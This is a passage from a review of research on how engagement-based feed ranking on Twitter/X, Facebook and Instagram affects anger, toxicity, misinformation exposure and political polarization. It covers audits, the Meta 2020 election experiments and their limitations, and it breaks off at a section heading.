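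The advantage of partisan outlets over centrist ones fits an earlier audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos, described in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). They set up bots to imitate users from different communities, and found that the ranked feed showed the bots more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources.

Huszár and colleagues did not establish what caused the tilt. Parties use Twitter differently, and those on the right may post more of what gets likes and replies. Twitter had also been using the holdback for four years to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing, partly in response to the experiment. Above all, the experiment had only two groups, one with ranking and one without. Twitter would have needed a third group, with the same ranker but different weights, to learn whether the points for replies produced the tilt.

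A political tilt is also not the harm most critics have in mind. The team had planned to study abuse and misinformation as well, but prioritized politics because the outside data on it were better.

### Anger, hostility and what users want

The 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring those harms. Their browser extension covered the screen while it copied each participant's ranked tweets, so participants didn't see them before rating them. They then rated tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. The 806 participants could take part up to four times over two weeks in February, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

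For each tweet, participants answered questions about the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also reported whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds:

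| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | 0.24 |
| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | 0.08 |
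| Wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) after seeing the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that a platform tests whether its rankings bring people back.

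The last two rows show that engagement has some value as a proxy for what people want. Participants liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, and liked it less only when the tweets were political. The result for political tweets agrees with what platform employees told Cunningham and colleagues about political posts, and it weakens the reply that an angry feed merely reflects people's tastes.

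These effects, measured in standard deviations, are hard to compare with those from other studies. Milli and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the feed, then divided the gap between feeds by the standard deviation of those averages across people. Averages vary less than ratings of single tweets, so the same gap looks larger on this scale. The researchers also entered zero for hostility and partisanship whenever a participant considered a tweet non-political. A feed with more political tweets would therefore score higher on both, even if its political tweets were no more hostile or partisan than those in the other feed. The anger figure for political tweets alone does not have this problem, and it is the largest in the table.

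### A feed ordered by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets instead of the ten that Twitter had selected, with ties broken at random.

This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's selection, both in the tweets and in readers' reactions. It was also less partisan, nearly all because it showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, and less hostile, nearly all because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings toward the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

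Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. The result contrasts with the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, in which the engagement-based feed was the one that favored the user's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side more deliberately, on reflection as well as on impulse.

They also tried breaking ties differently, choosing tweets without hostility toward political opponents when a participant had given several the same score. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Participants had only three answers to choose from, so ties must have been common, and a platform could apparently use them to serve a second goal with little loss to the first.

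This is among the most direct comparisons of two metrics in the research on feeds. Both selections ranked the same person's tweets at the same moment, highest score first, but one scored them by predicted actions and the other by what the person said. Anger and hostility fell with the second score even though the tweets were still ranked, as the metric explanation predicts.

The small pool weakens the comparison, though, because Twitter's system optimized for engagement much harder than the researchers optimized for stated preference. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets in each original feed appeared in both, which left about 18 different tweets to choose from, and more than half of those went into the third feed. Twitter's system started with about 1,500 candidates. The optimization explanation also predicts less harm when a ranker selects less aggressively. Choosing the ten best-rated tweets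 out of 1,500 might have brought out problems that a choice among 18 could not, such as flattering or one-sided posts that everyone says they want.

Twitter's engagement-based ranker had also picked more than half of the pool. People might welcome civil posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them. The researchers had participants' real answers for every tweet, while a platform would have to rely mostly on predictions, which can be poor.

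### Toxic tweets under different baselines

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) recorded what 463 volunteers, recruited largely through the French media, saw on their desktop screens in early 2023. It compared the tweets each participant saw with everything the accounts they followed had posted over about two weeks, excluding retweets, rather than with a chronological feed. If the feed displayed 10% of those accounts' tweets overall but 15% of their toxic ones, toxic tweets would be amplified by 50%.

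In the French audit, ranking increased the share of toxic tweets (those containing insults, threats or obscenities) by 48.7%. Only 2.2% of tweets from followed accounts were toxic, so this amounts to about one extra toxic tweet in every ninety. The share of negative tweets rose by only 5.8%, and the share of neutral ones fell by 8.7%. The French audit thus found an effect in the same direction as the American one, but it suggests that ranking affects general tone much less than it affects the frequency of insults and threats.

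Twitter's metric probably contributed to the amplification of toxic tweets, because it gave replies a large weight in 2023 and toxic tweets received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets. Yet the tweets with the highest reply rates almost vanished from participants' feeds, with an amplification of −97.4%. Bouchaud and colleagues attribute this to Twitter's preference for fresh material. Their measure of reply rates may also contribute. They divided replies by views weeks after a tweet appeared, so a tweet that Twitter never recommended could have a high reply rate because only the author's friends saw it.

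The audit also confirms that prolific posters create a problem for chronological baselines. The ranking amplified accounts that had posted fewer than about 1.4 tweets a week by 162% and reduced exposure to those that posted more than ten a day by 22%. The political results are less uniform than the right-wing tilt in the holdback. For users on the left, the ranking amplified like-minded accounts by about 21%. For users on the center-right, it showed fewer tweets from like-minded accounts and 88% more from accounts further to the right, but this group had only 33 participants.

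In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found that people with ranked timelines saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a slightly lower rate than others, but saw more of them in total because they viewed more tweets. For example, someone who views 120 tweets at a rate of 1.9% would see more of these tweets than someone who views 100 at 2%.

The conflict with the French audit may come from different definitions of abuse or different baselines. Bandy and Lazovich compared what different users saw, while Bouchaud and colleagues compared what users saw with what the accounts they followed had posted. Either way, Bandy and Lazovich found a harm that depends on how much people use the platform. Ranking by a better metric could lower the rate of abuse but still increase the amount each person sees if it kept people scrolling longer.

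### X in late 2024

Those audits describe Twitter before it became X. Two more recent audits, both published in the summer of 2026, examined X's feed around the 2024 US presidential election.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts meant to behave more like people. Earlier audits of this kind often kept such accounts passive. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), for instance, used 18 accounts that never engaged with a tweet, to isolate the influence of whom they followed. Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas, each with an age, education, home city and political outlook taken from population data, and created 80 accounts for each. The language model GPT-4o played the personas, reading every post and deciding whether to like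 it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

Each of the 1,120 accounts browsed the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed four times a day for 24 days in November 2024. The researchers compared the share of posts of each type in the two feeds:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change under ranking | Accounts with left-leaning personas | Accounts with right-leaning personas |
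|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |

Ranking gave right-leaning posts about the same boost whatever the persona's politics. Personalization does not easily explain this, because it should have favored left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas. The boost may instead come from posts by unfollowed accounts, which appear only in the "For You" feed. The French audit gives this some support. For participants on the left, far-right tweets were about four times as common among tweets from unfollowed accounts as among tweets from accounts they followed.

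GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do, although each account's two feeds reflect the same behavior. All the accounts were new, and the researchers told the model to act on at least one post in five, which is more than most people do. The split by ideology is based on 14 invented personas, so the striking contrast for toxic posts needs to be replicated with more.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 real users in September and October 2024. They considered only posts from followed accounts, to remove differences in where the posts came from. A language model labeled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and participants reported how important each value was to them. The researchers then calculated how closely two orders of the posts agreed, on a scale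 from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

People's values agreed moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but disagreed slightly with those that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). The ranking promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

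Epstein and colleagues looked for the reason in how people engaged with posts. The agreement between people's own values and those in the posts they liked or reposted was between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, it was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People seem to reply partly to argue, but the ranker treated these replies as a sign of interest and weighted them heavily. Democrats who argued with conservative posts may therefore have caused it to show them more.

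If this is right, the metric is at fault in a specific way that a platform could correct. But the evidence is thin. The researchers had 961 labeled engagements from 149 people, and 6.8% of those were replies, so the result appears to rest on about 65 replies. They describe the mechanism as consistent with their data but not yet tested.

It also conflicts with the view of Li and Gao, who treat replies as thoughtful responses. Among tweets about the 2024 election with equal total engagement, they found that replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. They then simulated X's ranking with different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility tweets, and sometimes widened it. The gap did narrow when they added a threshold, so that a tweet could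 not get its full score from likes and reposts unless the model also predicted enough replies and quotations.

Both views could be correct, because they concern different harms. Argumentative replies might raise the ranking of posts that offend a reader's values, while posts from unreliable sites might spread mainly through quick likes and reposts. In that case, giving replies less weight would reduce the first problem but leave the second unchanged or make it worse.

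X later cut the weight its ranking gives to replies, so repeating the 2024 audit would help test whether replies cause the mismatch of values. If they do, the mismatch should be smaller. X has also replaced its prediction model, which would complicate interpreting the result. Neither audit covers the current system.

### From a reaction to an attitude

None of these audits measured lasting attitudes. Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues who reported feeling worse about the other side were describing their reaction to a tweet still on the screen. Such reactions might build up over months of scrolling, fade within the hour, or have little effect on people who have already read many similar tweets. The study's effect of −0.17 standard deviations on these reactions is compatible with all three possibilities.

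The survey also made people carefully read and answer questions about tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The home timeline is also only part of what people see. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), in which users of X spent a week with each kind of timeline, found that more than half of the tweets they saw came from elsewhere on the platform.

Other gaps could make the audits understate the effect of ranking. If people write angrier tweets because angry tweets do well, the anger appears in the chronological feed too. The ranked feed also introduces users to accounts that they later follow, so over time it affects what appears in their chronological feed.

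## Facebook and Instagram experiments around the 2020 election

Meta and a group of outside academics ran the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a series of randomized experiments around the presidential election, to find out whether a ranked feed changes lasting attitudes. For separate groups of volunteers, they switched off ranking, removed reshares, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, removed untrustworthy sources or deactivated the account. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and results from the experiment on untrustworthy sources followed in July 2026.

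### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and, according to Iyer, chose 15 more researchers to work with them. Meta paid for the project. The academics took no money for their work, though nine disclosed other ties to the company, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

In August and September 2020, Meta put survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. People who consented agreed to answer up to five surveys and share data on what they saw and did on the platform, and they could withdraw at any time. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. The teams had preregistered their analyses by filing a list of the outcomes and tests they would use before they had any data. This stops researchers from trying many outcomes and reporting only the interesting results. Nyhan,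 Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, explain that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any results.

However, the academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. Meta kept that data, but the academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen. They also relied on Meta's software to identify political posts and each user's political leaning.

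Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer for three years, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for others. Some academics had wanted to test whether new interventions reduced polarization. Meta refused anything that required new engineering, so the researchers mostly removed or reduced things already in the feed. None of these experiments tested different weights for likes and comments.

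Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data, since another team on the project was using it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

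Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, though they had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The reason may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to publish in leading journals. The order doesn't bias any single result, but it meant that the public first heard about the project through a series of studies that found no effect.

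### Three months on a chronological feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. The change applied to some volunteers from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a separate sample took part on Instagram.

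People on the chronological feed used the platforms much less. Eckles (2023) reports in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that time on Facebook fell by 21%. Eckles, a former Facebook employee, had written down a prediction of 8% in advance. He suspects that the loss grew over the three months, because people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and so have even less reason to log in. Iyer puts the fall at 73%, apparently by mistake, since 73% is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook than the average monthly user. Some of the lost time went to other apps, with increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube.

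The chronological feed also had different content. The table gives shares of what participants saw on Facebook:

| Type of content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

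The first two rows follow from percentage changes in the project's own summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% and political content by about 15%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose from 1.3% of the feed to about 1.6%, and uncivil content did not decrease.

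People on the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook, so these are shares of a smaller total. If the number of posts they viewed fell in proportion to their time, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources each day than people on the algorithmic feed, and less than half as many uncivil posts.

The surveys found no significant change in attitudes on either platform. The researchers measured affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other), issue polarization (how far policy opinions divide along party lines), knowledge of the election and the news, and political participation, including voting. Eckles notes that the standard errors for survey outcomes were at least 0.01 standard deviations (SD). The 95% margins of error, which are about twice the standard errors, were therefore at least about 0.02 SD in either direction.

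The chronological feed may have reduced people's knowledge of news. The paper's main estimates weight participants so that the sample resembles Facebook's users in general, which makes the estimates less precise. Eckles reports that without these weights, people on the chronological feed knew 0.035 SD less about recent news, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.061. That is plausible for people who had cut their time on Facebook by a fifth, and it is not obviously a harm of either feed.

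### Removing reshares, like-minded sources and untrustworthy sources

Three companion experiments left ranking on and changed the supply of posts. Each lasted about three months.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. Of the 14.6 million people who saw the project's invitation, 193,880 (1.3%) had consented to take part. According to Iyer, removing reshares reduced the proportion of content posted by friends by 10 percentage points, and posts from Groups took most of that space. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan news. Their time on Facebook fell by about 5%, much less than with the chronological feed. Polarization did not change significantly. Eckles had expected affective polarization to fall by 0.02 SD, but he gives an unweighted interval from a fall of 0.005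 SD to a rise of 0.030 SD, so his prediction was wrong. Participants also seem to have learned less news, because reshares carry reliable reporting as well as rumors.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber idea that people mostly hear from their own side. They first measured what all American adults on Facebook saw. For the median user, half of the feed came from friends, Pages and Groups with the same political leaning, and about 15% came from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. Explicitly political posts made up 6.9% of the median feed.

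The researchers lowered the scores of posts from like-minded sources for half of 23,377 volunteers. They made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people with a nearly empty feed. The share of like-minded content dropped from 53.7% to 36.2%, or from about 143 posts a day to 92. Content from sources on the other political side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from neutral sources rose by more. Uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

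The change had no measurable effect on the eight attitudes that the researchers had named in advance. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. None of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, was significant after correction. People saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to comment on or reshare each one, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. This change in behavior is relevant to the view that users' own choices cause the harm.

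*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports the experiment mentioned earlier, which cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% without changing attitudes. According to a University of Technology Sydney (UTS) commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers and measured ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and trust in the media.

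The treatment cut posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, but the average Facebook user saw few of these posts to begin with. It removed about 3 of the 250 posts a user viewed each day on Facebook, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. For the typical participant, the experiment tested whether losing about 1% of the feed changes someone's politics within three months. But for the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and Groups. The null result for the heaviest consumers is less precise than the one for participants overall.

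The definition of "untrustworthy" also limits the result. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods twice, and all other sources counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers caught. The experiment would be hard to repeat because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

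Another experiment removed political advertisements for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivating an account is a much larger change than altering its feed, so it provides a useful comparison. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups therefore went through the same procedure for different lengths of time, and the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks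 off the platform.

Most of the people paid to leave kept to the agreement. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15–20% of them used the platform, compared with about 90% before the experiment. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for this to estimate the effect of leaving completely. Members of the control group who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps combined, and spent the rest of the time on other things.

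| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook (SD) | 95% interval, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 | |
| Telling true claims from circulating misinformation | +0.042 | |
| Political participation | −0.167 | |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 | −0.062 to 0.000 |

Only the effects on news knowledge and participation met the researchers' standard for significance. People who left Facebook were less likely to know, for example, that the Pope had said he supported same-sex civil unions. They were also less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but turnout did not change. Issue polarization did not change significantly either, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD. Leaving Instagram had similar or smaller effects.

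Iyer describes a 2025 paper on the same volunteers, which found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations (SD). The Instagram result was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, although the estimate for women aged 18 to 24 was larger, at 0.111 SD. The Facebook result shows that being on the platform during a tense election made people feel slightly worse, but it doesn't show that ranking was responsible, because leaving also removes news, arguments and the habit of checking the phone.

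The effect of deactivation is an upper limit on the harm from ranking only if the rest of the platform does no good. If ranking raised affective polarization by 0.05 SD while contact with friends of other views lowered it by 0.02 SD, leaving the platform would reduce polarization by 0.03 SD. The chronological-feed experiment helps separate these effects because it removed the ranking but let users keep their friends. It found no significant change in polarization.

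### How to read the null results

A null result means that researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. How much it rules out depends on the width of the interval around the estimate. In the last row of the table, the best estimate is that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD. The interval runs from no change to a reduction of 0.062 SD, so the data fit reasonably well with any true effect in that range, but badly with a reduction of 0.1 SD or a noticeable increase in hostility to the other party.

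The interval barely touches zero, and the result would have passed the usual significance test on its own. But it failed the stricter test that Allcott and colleagues had committed to in advance. They were testing eight main outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive.

An effect of 0.062 SD is small by the usual rule of thumb in psychology, under which even 0.1 is small. However, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. A reduction of 0.062 SD, which the experiment cannot rule out, would undo about three years of that growth in five weeks.

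It is hard to test whether feed ranking drives the national trend, because polarization grows slowly. At the same rate of 0.021 SD a year, it grows by about 0.005 SD in three months. If ranking caused all of this growth, and switching it off stopped further growth without reversing past growth, a three-month experiment would have to detect an effect of 0.005 SD. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, nearly four times as large.

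In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham also argues that the feed experiments were not big enough to test whether social media contributed substantially to the nationwide growth in affective polarization. The experiments put the effect below 0.03 SD, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1 SD. He thinks there are other reasons to doubt that social media made a substantial contribution.

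The null results do rule out a large effect that appears quickly. Milli and colleagues had found that ranked tweets made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17 SD while the tweets were still on the screen. If such reactions quickly built up into lasting attitudes, three months without ranking should have produced a visible difference. The platforms and scales differ, so this is not a direct test, but the null results make it more likely that such reactions fade or mostly no longer change people's attitudes.

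Meta drew a broader conclusion. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner told Hendrix that this went beyond the papers' findings, and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. The journal *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. The academic leaders had stopped Meta from releasing his statement ahead of the papers.

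### The break-glass measures

The ranked feed in these experiments differed from Facebook's normal one because Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to it around the election. These "break-glass" measures were intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures changed the control group's feed while the chronological-feed experiment was running, and that the paper on that experiment had not reported them.

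Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 until 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that this share was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, or equivalently 68.8% higher on the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may have come from the emergency measures, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

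A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain some of the difference but not all of it. Assume that the 24% fall applies to the content Guess and colleagues measured and that the measures had no effect on the chronological feed:

| When the measures were active | Untrustworthy content under normal ranking | How much more the chronological feed had |
|---|---|---|
| Never (the published comparison) | 2.6% | 69% |
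| From 3 November, 51 of the 91 days | 3.0% | 46% |
| Throughout the experiment | 3.4% | 28% |

In each case the chronological feed still has more untrustworthy content. The true figure could lie outside this range, because the inputs are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted any source that fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. The decline and the experiment cover different periods, and the wave of false claims around the election may have distorted the estimate. The start dates of most of the 63 measures are also not public. Some may have begun before election day, since another paper from the project, summarized by Iyer, found that views of widely reshared misinformation dropped to near zero in the two weeks before the vote.

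The two groups were still comparable despite the emergency measures, so the difference between them is a real effect of having one feed or the other in late 2020. But the null result on attitudes applies to a ranked feed that Meta was cleaning up during the experiment, and ordinary ranking might have had a different effect. The same limitation applies to other papers. The control-group figures are identical in the papers on the chronological, no-reshares and like-minded experiments, so these experiments appear to have shared a control group. Rizoiu makes the same objection to the experiment on untrustworthy sources.

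The original paper acknowledged that its results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time. According to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science editors raise new doubts on Meta's claims it isn't polarizing*, *Science* editor Holden Thorp said in September 2024 that no correction was warranted, but he wanted people who cited the paper before that year's election to know about the concerns. The journal still published a correction that December (Guess, 2024).

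Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), have since defended its independence in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how to code the variables, or that it was part of a corporate effort to absolve the platforms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* maintains that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

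The academics are more convincing about who chose the analyses and wrote the papers. But their control over the analysis could not protect the studies from changes to the feed itself. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms, unlike researchers, do not preregister anything, so a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed. They do not show that Meta did this, and fear of violence over the election result is enough to explain the measures it took.

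### Spillover, short duration and prior exposure

Even a perfect control group would not have revealed what happens when a whole platform changes its ranking. Suppose that a person's polarization depends partly on their own feed and partly on how everyone else's feed works:

polarization = a · (own feed is ranked) + b · (share of all users with ranked feeds)

The first bracket is 1 for someone with a ranked feed and 0 for someone with a chronological feed. The second is almost 1 for everyone in the experiment, because nearly all of Facebook's users kept the ranked feed. The control group's score is a + b and the treated group's is b, so the difference between them is a. Switching the whole platform to a chronological feed would change polarization by a + b.

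If a were 0.01 SD and b were 0.10 SD, for instance, the experiment would very probably produce a null result even though ranking was raising everyone's polarization by 0.11 SD. This example shows only that the experiment cannot detect b. It is not evidence that b is large, and b could be negative.

The most likely source of b is what people choose to post. If about half of the 23,000 participants had the chronological feed, they made up one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. A politician with 100,000 followers would have had about five of them as followers. The politician would have had little reason to write calmer posts for five readers, who still received whatever was written for the ranked feed. If European parties did turn negative in response to MSI, as they told Facebook, an experiment on individuals would have missed that effect. Milli and colleagues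 make the same point about incentives, and Allcott and colleagues add that closing a platform for everyone could change what the news media cover.

Measuring b would require changing the feeds of whole communities, such as clusters of friends or entire countries, and comparing them with communities left alone. There are far fewer communities than users, so such an experiment would be much less precise than one that compares individual users.

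Another limit is that participants answered the surveys only weeks or months after the change, though many had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of that earlier use. If ranking had already shaped whom people befriended and what they believed, removing it for three months might not reverse this. However, they found no sign that the effect varied with age or with how long ago a person had joined. If long exposure had made people resistant to further change, newer users should have reacted more. Turning ranking on may also have a different effect from turning it off, and the 2023 experiment on X was able to test this.

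The election probably made attitudes harder to move. Participants were also hearing about politics from television, friends and campaign advertising, and Wagner thinks an election is when researchers are least likely to find a reduction in polarization. He would have started almost two years earlier and varied the timing. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes of any kind. An earlier experiment gives some support to the idea that the election mattered. Allcott and colleagues note that people who left Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarized on the issues by 0.10 SD, which is well outside the range consistent with the 2020 data. They suggest that the results may differ because a presidential election is saturated with political information, or because the two studies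 chose different issues.

### Less misinformation, more incivility

In the chronological-feed experiment, switching off the ranking reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources. The uncivil share was about 75% higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. This mixed result is hard to reconcile with the view that optimization as such causes harm, because switching off the ranking should then have reduced harmful content in general.

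This is partly because the ranked feed did more than maximize predicted engagement. By the fall of 2020, Facebook was demoting misinformation and had replaced the downstream term for political and health posts. It stopped weighting angry reactions at about the time the experiment began. The break-glass measures were in addition to these changes. When Meta gave people a chronological feed, it removed both the engagement predictions and many of the corrections its staff had added to counteract them. Eckles was unsure beforehand how much of the system the switch would disable, for example whether Facebook would still filter out spam.

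If that is what happened, the rise in untrustworthy content measures how much the corrections had been reducing it, and the fall in incivility measures how much rewarding comments and reactions had been increasing it. The incivility result also agrees with the French and American audits, which found more toxic or hostile tweets under Twitter's ranking. This reading favors the metric explanation, since Facebook was reducing one harm by changing what the ranker rewarded and penalized while still ranking. It remains an interpretation because the experiment switched off the corrections and the rewards together.

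Another possible explanation is the supply of posts. A chronological feed gives more space to frequent posters, which on Facebook include busy Pages and Groups as well as friends. For this reason, Eckles had predicted large increases in content from Groups and from untrustworthy sources. Tech Policy Press points out that a feed with only friends' original posts, newest first, would probably perform very differently. If this explanation is right, some of the difference between the two feeds comes from the choice of baseline and is weak evidence about the effects of optimization.

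Ranking also raised the like-minded share of content from 48.1% to 53.7% and the opposing share from 18.7% to 20.7%, while the share from neutral sources fell. Another study from the project, which followed political news links among 208 million American users, found that liberal and conservative audiences were more separated in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and more separated still in what they clicked on or shared. Ranking influences the first step, but the last depends mostly on people's own choices, which also determine the Pages and Groups they follow.

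Separating these explanations would require at least two more groups of users, one with a feed ranked by predicted engagement alone, without the penalties for misinformation, and one with a chronological feed that kept those penalties. If untrustworthy content were common in the first feed and rare in the second, Facebook's penalties would explain the low figure in 2020 better than its engagement metric. Deliberately giving people a feed without safeguards would raise an ethical problem that the academics had tried to avoid, which is why Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. The chronological feed with penalties would not raise this problem, but it would have required some of the new engineering that Meta had ruled out.

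## Turning X's algorithm on and off in 2023

Almost everyone in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had used a ranked feed for years, so those experiments could test only what happens when ranking stops. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also tested what happens when ranking starts, by recruiting some people who already used X's chronological feed. In their experiment, run in the summer of 2023, turning ranking on moved users' opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move opinions the other way.

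### Two experiments in one

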